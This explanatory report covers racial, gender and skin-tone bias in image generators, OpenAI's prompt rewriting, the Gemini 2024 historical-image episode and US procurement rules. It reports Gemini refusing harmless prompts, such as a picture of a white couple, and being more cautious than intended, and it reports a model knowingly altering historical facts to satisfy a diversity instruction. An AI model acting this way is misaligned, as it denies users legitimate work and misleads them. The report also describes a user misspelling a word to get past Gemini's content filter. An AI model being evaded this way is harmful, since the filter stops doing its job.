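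People given the same race label can also differ widely in skin tone. The people labelled Black had an average L* of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. That range of almost 19 points is three times the largest effect of relighting in Thong and colleagues' test. If Imagen began drawing Black people in proportion to their share of the census population, it would pass an audit that measured only race, even if all of them had fairly light skin.

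In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, DeepFace classified about 96% of the people from both Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as White, but Gemini's people had darker skin. They averaged between 4 and 5 on the Monk scale for most prompts, compared with about 3.5 for GPT Image, even though DeepFace labelled 2.4% of GPT Image's people Black and none of Gemini's. Makeup may explain part of the difference, since 94% of Gemini's people were women.

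Skin lightness is a poor substitute for race. Thong and colleagues measured skin lightness in portraits of people who had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and White groups, but Latino and White people had similar lightness, and both Indian and Black people tended to have dark skin. An image set containing only White and Black people could therefore cover the whole range from light to dark.

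Naming a group in the prompt can narrow the range of skin tones further. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma*, prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for images of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. They measured variety with ΔE, which measures how different two colours look. In SDXL's images, the skin tones within a group differed from the group's average by a ΔE of only 5.04, and people can hardly see differences below 5. A model can therefore include every group but give each one almost a single skin tone.

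Images with a wide range of skin tones can still show similar faces. Mucher and colleagues compared faces using embeddings from face-recognition software. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion produced the faces that were most alike, despite their range of skin tones. In all three, the faces of people labelled Black resembled one another more than faces within other groups did.

Skin tone also lacks an obvious reference distribution. The US census records race but not skin tone, so there are no official figures for how many American nurses fall on each step of the Monk scale. Auditors can compare models or prompts with one another, as Mucher and Maurya and their colleagues did, or use equal shares of each skin tone as the reference. But they can't measure how far a model's skin tones are from those of the workforce.

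### Whose population counts?

The Virginia results depend on a US reference. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that Asian people would be much more common in a world reference, and that Stable Diffusion's images are closer to such a mix. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | TVD from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | – |
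| Reference resembling the US | 60% | 13% | 7% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Reference resembling the world | 20% | 18% | 54% | 8% | 0.12 |

The same images look badly skewed against one reference population and fairly accurate against the other. The world population isn't a neutral reference, though, because the categories are still American. If "Asian" covers more than half of humanity, a generator could fill that share entirely with East Asian people and still score well.

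When a prompt names a place, the local population is the natural reference, because the user has said which population they mean. Baltimore is majority Black, so Imagen's large surplus of White people in images of someone from Baltimore is hard to defend. The right reference for surnames is less clear. The Virginia team used 2010 US census data, but most people named Chen or Kim don't live in the United States.

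A prompt such as "a doctor" gives no location. Dina Bass, one of the Bloomberg reporters, told Marketplace in *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) that US job data were "not a perfect comparison" because Stable Diffusion's images are global. The choice of reference population could change the direction of a skew. If 15% of a generator's doctors were Black, Black people might be slightly overrepresented against a US reference but would be heavily underrepresented against a Nigerian one. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found mostly light skin in images of most of the 12 occupations it tested, which would be a much larger skew against a Nigerian or Indian reference than against an American one.

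The image model receives only the words of the prompt, so it can't match the workforces of both countries at once. A product built on it could account for the user's location, but many users want pictures for an audience elsewhere. When a prompt doesn't name a place, an auditor can at least report the gap between the images and each of several populations. The University of Virginia's public version of the audit, *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, can test any model on the hosting service Replicate, but it too compares the results with US data.

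### The legal case for reporting gaps

Mucher and colleagues chose US data partly because they want American public institutions, such as school districts, to be able to use the audit. They argue that these institutions would take a legal risk if they set racial targets for image generators. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against adjusting representation to mirror the racial make-up of a community. A public body that required an AI company to meet racial targets might also be forcing the company to express a message, which the First Amendment restricts.

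The audit instead uses prompts with jobs, places and surnames, which don't mention race but may reveal a racial pattern. US courts and agencies already accept similar indirect evidence, such as how employers treat applicants with "ethnic" names or whether a bank refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods. The audit reports the gaps without requiring anyone to close them.

Mucher and colleagues compare such a report to a factual disclosure. A federal appeals court objected to a California law that made companies assess whether their content could harm children, but in a Texas case, a court declined to block a rule that made platforms disclose how their algorithms use information. Mucher and colleagues think their audit "arguably" belongs with the Texas rule. They also argue that the Constitution restricts classifying people by race to give them benefits or burdens, but does not restrict labelling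 the race of generated faces to investigate a product.

None of the cited cases concerns an image generator, so the argument remains untested. It also doesn't separate measuring skew from choosing a target as fully as it seems to. If a school district buys the model with the lowest TVD from the census, it has made the census its target, whatever the audit report recommends.

Reporting the gap for each group leaves more of the choice of standard to the institution. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and ask whether a model should reflect that or show a more equal future. If 2% of the lawyers in a model's images were Black, a district would know that the model fell short of both standards. If the figure were 8%, the district would have to decide which standard to use.

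## OpenAI's prompt rewriting, from DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images

Companies that sell image generators can change who appears in the pictures, so they also have to choose a reference distribution. OpenAI made the first large commercial attempt in July 2022, when it changed DALL·E 2 to show a wider mix of people and named the world's population as its reference. It has since changed its method and its stated goal, and its measurements of the results are hard to reconcile with those of outside auditors.

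### Filtering the training data

An earlier safety measure had made the skew worse. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from the training data with classifiers set to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant removing many harmless images too. To check the effect, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more images of men than of women, and the second produced almost only images of men.

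OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers were themselves biased. The captions supported the idea that women had been lost, because the filters removed only about 5% of the dataset but cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now make up 47.8% of their combined uses (86/180). This shift of about 2 percentage points seems too small to remove nearly all the female CEOs, so the filters may have removed some kinds of pictures much more often than others, or the model may have magnified the change.

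To repair this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its own illustration uses a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. Real images don't come in such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

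weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so images that resemble the removed ones count more in training. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the one trained on all the data.

The reference here was the unfiltered training data. OpenAI wanted to undo the filter's effect and did not try to correct the skew in the original data, so even a perfect fix would have produced mostly male CEOs.

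### Adding words to the prompt

During the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI asked early users not to share realistic pictures of faces while it worked on the model's biases (*DALL·E 2 update*). Before 18 July 2022, a request for a CEO was likely to produce a White man and a request for a nurse a White woman, according to Freethink's *Text-to-image AIs are changing art forever*. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a technique to make the pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population", which it applied "at the system level" to prompts such as "firefighter" that did not specify race or gender. Two days later, in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it said it would invite a million people from its waiting list.

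OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes three tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research:

| Zhang's prompt | Person in the picture | Text in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "a person holding a sign that says" | Black woman | BLACK |
| "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says" | Woman | FEMALE |
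| A pixel-art stick figure "in front of a text sign that says" | Man | BLACK MALE |

Each prompt stops just before the words on the sign. If the system appends "black", the model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and draws a sign with that word on it. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain readable text unless the prompt includes it, which makes coincidence unlikely.

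An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The signs show which words the system can add but not how often it adds them, and estimating the weights would take hundreds of such pictures. New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, and OpenAI refused.

The spokesperson described weights that didn't depend on the job. This comes close to an equal-shares reference for gender, for nurses and firefighters alike, but is far from one for race, because more than half of the added racial terms would have to describe Asian people.

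Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that left the culture behind the training data unchanged. That is fair, although users who want varied pictures may not care what produced them. More importantly for auditing, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that without transparency the public can't assess how far such models have inherited bias.

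### What "12 times more likely" means

The only result OpenAI published with the announcement came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no sample size, question wording or starting figure. If "12 times" is taken literally, the starting figure can't have been above 8.3%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. But a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both fit the claim.

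Even with the missing figures, the result would measure whether people perceived the images as diverse, not how closely the images matched the world's population. The University of Virginia section used an invented world-like reference of 20% White, 18% Black, 54% Asian and 8% Hispanic people. DALL·E 2 returned four images per prompt. A generator that always drew one person from each group would look diverse to almost every user, but its TVD from that reference would be 0.29. If a generator matched the reference exactly, about 9% of its sets (0.54⁴) would show four Asian people, and users would probably say those sets weren't diverse.

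### DALL·E 3: a language model writes the prompt

Prompt rewriting became a standard part of the product with DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, turned the user's request into a more detailed prompt for the image model. OpenAI calls this "grounding". The more the prompt specifies, the less the image model fills in from its own associations. Given "A portrait of a veterinarian", GPT-4 wrote several different scenes, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that the scenes described more varied people.

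OpenAI did this because the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly White, young and female. The female majority is surprising because OpenAI's broad filters on sexual and violent images had previously removed many pictures of women. One possible reason is that OpenAI had loosened those filters for DALL·E 3, partly to keep more of these pictures. Another is that the trial pictures depended on what users requested.

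To test the rewriting, OpenAI checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what mix. It compared six set-ups, some of which passed the prompt through a second language model:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

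*Scores from OpenAI, which combine accuracy on several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another.*

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex. That version achieved about a fifth of the available improvement (3.2 of 16.3 points). These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's rules for prompts, so a system could score perfectly and still produce skewed pictures if the image model didn't follow the prompt.

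Rewriting had side effects too. When a prompt asked for tiny potato kings, the system put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young White woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Adding "Japanese" to a description of a man reading in a park changed the scenery behind him as well as his ethnicity. In a picture of two musicians, describing the guitarist as "Asian" also made the violinist look Asian, but "African" had no such effect. The mix of people in the pictures can therefore differ from the mix named in the prompts, even when the model follows every instruction.

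By then OpenAI had also stopped naming the world's population as its goal. It wrote that its choices might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". This left auditors without a stated distribution to check the product against.

### The figures from March 2025

OpenAI published much more detailed results when it built image generation into GPT-4o, a model that also writes text. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares the new system with DALL·E 3 on prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as "three construction workers".

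| Measure | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people | 7% | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
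| Skin tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

*Results from OpenAI, with its three Asian categories added together. Entropy runs from 0 (everyone in one category) to 1 (equal shares). The last two rows use 20 attempts per prompt.*

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on most of these measures, but it still drew men in almost four-fifths of its pictures of individuals. The entropy score shows that the skew within single prompts was even greater. If every prompt had produced 79% men and 21% women, gender entropy would have been

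−(0.79 · log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 · log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

and about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders within 20 attempts. OpenAI reports 0.27 and 46%. Most of the women must therefore have come from a minority of the prompts, while more than half of the prompts produced 20 people of the same gender.

The share of prompts that produced both genders is a lenient measure, because one woman in 20 pictures counts as much as ten. It also rises with the number of pictures generated. A prompt that produces women 5% of the time has a 64% chance of showing at least one in 20 pictures (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 99% chance in 100. Pictures of three people also raise the share, because each one provides more chances to show both genders.

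That can't explain why women's share was so much higher in images of groups than in images of individuals (44% compared with 21% for GPT-4o). A prompt for several people lets a generator vary them within one picture, and OpenAI had deliberately made groups more diverse in DALL·E 3. An audit that pooled the two kinds of prompt would hide how rarely a request for one doctor produces a woman.

OpenAI writes that there is no single "correct" balance of gender or race, but it also planned to use entropy as a key measure of progress. Like the entropy score in Stable Bias, this measure makes equal shares the reference in practice, at least for the direction OpenAI wanted the system to move.

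The change in race looks different under other references. The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, while the combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4%. If Middle Eastern people count as White, GPT-4o's individuals have a TVD of 0.18 from the invented US-like reference in the previous section, down from 0.32 for DALL·E 3. Their TVD from the world-like reference is 0.53, down from 0.72. GPT-4o was therefore much closer to the US-like reference than to the one resembling the world population, which OpenAI had named in 2022. OpenAI's eventual goal is now to fit the images to each user's location.

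OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, adding variety where it doesn't belong, which had caused trouble for Google's Gemini in 2024. For prompts such as "The founding fathers", the people in the images matched the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o.

### No demographic figures in the 2026 cards

In 2025 OpenAI promised further work on demographic balance, including more diverse examples in the later stages of training. Neither the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) includes measurements that would show whether this worked. Both concentrate on blocking harmful images, preventing misuse in biology and marking images as AI-made. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt through reasoning and web searches before drawing, so the system could still add demographic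 details then.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance as the topics of the card for the next version, Images 2.6. When that version came out in November, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Information about who appears in such images now comes largely from outside audits, which tend to cover older versions.

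### BAFIS: DALL·E 3 in English and German

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared DALL·E 3 with four other generators. It used 151 occupations, several wordings in English and German, and four images per prompt, for 21,140 images in total. FairFace, a face classifier, assigned each face a gender and one of four racial categories.

DALL·E 3 drew women and men about equally often, while Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more than 55% men in both languages. The results for race were less balanced:

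| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

Klassert and colleagues find a strong preference for White faces in all five models. For DALL·E 3, that finding depends on comparing its 43% White faces with an equal share of 25%. Compared with a US census, 43% would be too low. DALL·E 3 was the only model below 50% in either language.

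DALL·E 3's results hardly changed between languages, whereas the White share in Stable Diffusion's images rose by 29 percentage points in German. Prompt rewriting probably explains much of this stability. DALL·E 3's system translates German prompts into English as it rewrites them, so the image model receives English either way. Klassert and colleagues found that its pictures for German prompts closely matched those for the equivalent English prompts, which is consistent with this explanation.

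The German gender results need more caution. A German job title such as *Buchhalter* (accountant) is grammatically masculine, so it isn't as neutral as the English word. The researchers also used prompts with the feminine form, *Buchhalterin*, which specify a woman. They left those prompts out of their main bias score, but the overall German shares appear to include them. That could explain why women made up 30% of the people shown in construction and maintenance jobs with German prompts and only 14% with English ones.

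The main bias score for gender is the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from equal shares, as in DALL-Eval. DALL·E 3 scored 0.195, the best of the five. With only four images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would average

(2/16) · 0.5 + (8/16) · 0.25 = 0.1875

because it would draw four people of the same gender in 2 of 16 equally likely cases and a 3–1 split in 8 of them. If Klassert and colleagues calculated each deviation from four single-person images, DALL·E 3's score is almost what chance alone would produce. Their paper calls the score comparable to a result of 0.198 for DALL·E 2 in DALL-Eval, but that figure belongs to minDALL-E, the small imitation of the first DALL·E. It can't show whether OpenAI's own models improved.

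Klassert and colleagues also asked website visitors to compare pairs of models in 459 contests. DALL·E 3 had the highest overall rating for bias, 129 points above Playground v2.5, which implies that people would prefer it about two times in three. For English prompts, Midjourney led by 6 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Like the "12 times" figure, these ratings measure perception, and voters judged the images against society's expectations, not a fixed distribution.

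### Auditing the system and the model

The published results for DALL·E 3 disagree about both gender and race:

| Audit | Prompts | Women | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, before tuning | Requests from early users | Majority | Mostly White |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Individuals | 14% | 90% White |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Groups | 35% | 81% White |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | Occupations | Majority in several roles | Mostly Asian |
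| Klassert and colleagues | Occupations, English | About half | 43% White |

The fourth row comes from *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), which tested several generators with and without added diversity instructions. With the instructions, all the CEOs and software engineers that DALL·E 3 generated were women. An instruction that corrects one generator can therefore push another, which already rewrites its prompts, far past equal shares.

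Different prompts and classifiers account for some of the disagreement. Different racial categories can't explain most of the gap between 90% and 43% White, because OpenAI counted only 3% of the people in DALL·E 3's images as Latino or Middle Eastern, the two groups BAFIS had no category for. The auditors may also have tested different systems. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and the API, the interface for software developers, sometimes had different safeguards around DALL·E 3 and could produce different results.

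With rewriting, the distribution that a user sees combines two distributions:

p(x | c) = Σ p(r | c) · p(x | r)

Here c is the user's prompt, r is each prompt the system might send instead, and x is the picture. The rewriter determines the first factor, and the image model determines the second. Suppose a model draws women in 5% of pictures of CEOs. If the system adds "female" to 30% of prompts and "male" to another 30%, and the pictures always match the added word, women appear in 0.30 + 0.40 · 0.05 = 32% of the pictures. The model hasn't changed, so a developer who uses it without the rewriter will still get 5%.

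OpenAI gave "CEO" as an example of a prompt that its technique for DALL·E 2 covered, yet Naik and Nushi later found almost no female chief executives when they used the API. The API may have sent their prompts to the model unchanged, but OpenAI's announcements don't settle this.

Auditing the system is the right way to learn what ChatGPT's users see, while auditing the model is more useful to developers who build on it or researchers who want to know what it learned. If auditors can see the rewritten prompts, they can audit both by counting the groups the prompts name and then checking whether the images match the prompts. Otherwise, they should at least record the interface, the date and any personal settings, since a company can change the rewriter without changing the model.

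Rewriting can also invalidate the usual margin of error, which assumes that each picture is an independent draw. If a rewriter put two women and two men in every set of four, 100 pictures would always contain 50 women, and the standard ±9.8 points would greatly overstate the uncertainty. For a product like this, an auditor should sample many separate requests and calculate the margin from the differences between them.

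## Gemini's 2024 historical images and the government response

Attempts to vary the people in generated images can go badly wrong when a prompt already implies who they should be. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated images of people of colour as German soldiers of 1943, and Google then stopped it from generating images of people for about six months. US President Donald Trump later cited such images to justify rules on which AI models the federal government may buy.

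### What users saw and what Google confirmed

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Gemini's image generation feature was about three weeks old and used a model called Imagen 2. In one widely shared example, an X user asked for "a 1943 German Solidier". The user misspelled the word deliberately because Gemini's filters would otherwise have blocked Nazi images, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. By the user's account in the Manila Bulletin, one of the four soldiers was White, one was Black and two were women of colour. Other users got pictures of the US Founding Fathers with an implausible range of skin tones.

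Some users complained about Gemini's refusals. Engadget reported that Gemini produced a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but refused to produce one of a white couple because it might perpetuate stereotypes.

Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" on 21 February and suspended all images of people the next day, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). On 23 February, Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

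Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning involved. It could have been extra training, prompt rewriting like OpenAI's, or a standing instruction to the language model.

Many critics saw a political motive. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported a surge of complaints about "woke" images, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described Gemini as often downplaying or ignoring White people. Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and said it was tuned this way because its users live all over the world. The pictures of soldiers don't show which account is right, because either a wish to leave White people out or a poorly tested attempt to please a worldwide audience could have produced them. The refusal to show a White couple is a separate problem, which a failure to recognise historical prompts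 doesn't explain, because that prompt named a group. It fits the caution that Google gave as its second cause, but that caution was evidently uneven.

The screenshots also can't show how often Gemini made these mistakes. Even if users had posted their results at random, three wrong soldiers out of four would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and users were surely more likely to post surprising results.

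Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. 9to5Google reported that Google still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of minors, and that it warned that not every image would be perfect.

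### Does the prompt leave the choice open?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a generator's doctors should match the workforce, the census or an even split. None of these references fits a German soldier in 1943, because the historical record already largely determines who could appear. A system that varies the people in its images therefore has to decide first whether the prompt leaves their demographics open, and it has to do so separately for each attribute:

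| Prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| "someone walking a dog" | Open | Open |
| "a Black teacher in a classroom" | Stated | Open |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | Implied by history | Implied by history |

The first two prompts are Raghavan's examples. He suggests that users may want a range of people for the first, and that Gemini should follow the second accurately.

A system can mistakenly treat a historical prompt as open, as Gemini did, or treat an open prompt as settled and leave the model's usual skew in place. If users sent a million prompts for pictures of people, 2% of them historical, and the system misjudged 5% of each kind, it would diversify 1,000 historical prompts by mistake and leave 49,000 open prompts uncorrected.

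The 1,000 mistakes would probably cause the company far more trouble, because a single picture of a Black Founding Father is visibly wrong, while no single picture of a male doctor can show a skew. A developer that worries mainly about embarrassing screenshots therefore has a reason to leave doubtful prompts alone, even if this produces many more skewed pictures of ordinary jobs.

Many prompts are hard to classify. "The Founding Fathers" contains no date, so a system that looked only for years would not recognize it as historical. "A nurse in the 1950s" contains a date but still allows some variation, and the natural reference is the nursing workforce of that decade in the country the user has in mind. The user's purpose can matter too, since someone designing a poster for a play with a mixed cast might want Founding Fathers like the ones Gemini drew.

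### The cost of diversity instructions

The first systematic test of this problem left out Gemini because it was suspended. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 756 groups of people who took part in historical events. It examined race for 600 of the groups and gender for the other 156.

GPT-4o proposed events for the test from different periods and cultures, along with the roles people played in them. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about the participants, and GPT-4o used these to label which racial or gender groups had been present and which had been in the majority. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct, so some of the errors in the results are probably due to incorrect labels.

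In each prompt, the researchers asked for the faces of representative people in one role at one event. They then added one of two diversity instructions: to show people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), or to draw the scene as if anyone could have had the role, regardless of race or gender. FairFace, the classifier used in BAFIS, labelled each detected face using seven racial categories and two genders.

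| Prompt to DALL·E 3 | Score for majority group | Score for groups present | Surplus racial groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| Same, plus "think step by step" | 78.5% | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Same, plus facts from a language model's memory | 78.6% | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| Same, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 79.6% | 69.0% | 1.0 |

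*Results for race from Wan and colleagues. All rows except the first are averages over the two diversity instructions. The last column is their diversity measure multiplied by the seven racial categories.*

The score for groups present is the share of the seven categories that an image correctly shows as present or absent. If everyone at an event was White and the image shows White, Black and East Asian people, two categories are wrong and five are right, so the image scores 5/7, or 71%. The diversity instructions raised the average number of wrong categories from about 2.5 to 3.0.

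The score for the majority group is high even for pictures that get the majority wrong. A picture that shows a Black majority where the real majority was White still gets 71%, because it correctly gives none of the other five groups a majority. The fall from 77.4% to 72.2% is therefore serious, and the lower score doesn't mean that 72% of the pictures had the right majority.

DALL·E 3's pictures had too many racial groups even without a diversity instruction. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may be partly responsible, and so may errors by the FairFace classifier. If a picture shows ten White faces and FairFace has a 5% chance of mislabelling each one, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that it will find at least one group that isn't there.

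Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy. Its score for groups present fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. This may only mean that it followed the instructions less closely.

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. That figure appears to be the average of four percentage increases for DALL·E 3, two for race (about 50% and 63%) and two for gender (both more than 300%). The gender increases start from a very low base, and one of them comes from a row of results with the same four scores as a row for Stable Diffusion, which suggests a copying error. The average increase for race, about 57%, is safer to quote.

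The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, accuracy did not measurably fall, perhaps because some of the added groups had taken part in the events shown.

To fix this, the researchers had a language model gather facts about the participants and add them to the prompt before DALL·E 3 generated the image. Facts retrieved from Wikipedia worked best, raising the score for groups present above what it was with no diversity instruction. For race, facts from the language model's memory did no better on average than telling it to think step by step. In one of the paper's examples, the model's step-by-step output included the fact that only men had been involved, but also a plan to change the gender mix because the instruction asked for diversity.

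The result for retrieved facts probably makes the fix look somewhat better than it is, because the fix searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that had produced the answer key. The test also used only historical prompts, so it shows that a system can correct such prompts once they are identified as historical, but not whether the same system would still vary the people in "a photo of a doctor".

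Newer systems seem to handle famous cases better. GPT-4o made fewer historical mistakes than DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's March 2025 test, but the scoring differs too much to compare the results with Wan and colleagues'. The test prompts also included the Founding Fathers, an example developers have known to check since 2024. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web in its thinking mode, which resembles the fix that uses retrieved facts.

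### The executive order and the purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the order to Gemini and to a similar failure by Meta's image tool.

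In the order, Trump blames the images on training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had made the narrower admission that it tuned Gemini to show a range of people and overlooked the prompts where this would be wrong. It never described this as a decision to sacrifice accuracy.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives DEI as its example of such a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

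Although the order opens with pictures, it defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". A standalone image generator falls outside that definition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, addressed the gap in its guidance of December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies that buy tools for generating images should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. For language models the requirements are firmer:

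- New contracts must require compliance with the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.
- Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.
- An agency can also ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests and any changes that a reseller has made.
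- A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It doesn't bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them.

By late 2026, agencies were writing the principles into contracts, in somewhat different forms. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test the model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use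 at any time.

The clause covers chatbots and similar products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It would therefore probably cover a chatbot that generates images, but it might not cover a standalone image model. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments.

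The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. On 20 October it sent its purchasing officials templates for applying both principles and told them compliance is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

### The case for the rules and the case against

Supporters of the order can point to a failure that Google admitted. A government office that uses AI to illustrate a history leaflet needs to depict people accurately, and it has good reason to avoid a product that changes them without notice. At the signing, Trump made a more political case, saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself is more restrained, setting conditions for the government's own purchases and stating that the government should be hesitant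 to regulate what private companies sell to others.

It also favours disclosure by letting sellers satisfy the neutrality principle if they reveal a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations, without handing over its weights. Users could have learned from such documents how Google tuned Gemini. Mhairi Aitken's objection to OpenAI's secret prompt rewriting in 2022 was unrelated to opposing diversity, and similar disclosure could have addressed part of it.

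Critics mostly object that nobody can tell what counts as ideological. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the company behind it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. She said "Hallelujah" in response to the removal of most of it from the GSA clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter version reduces the room for political pressure on companies but doesn't eliminate it.

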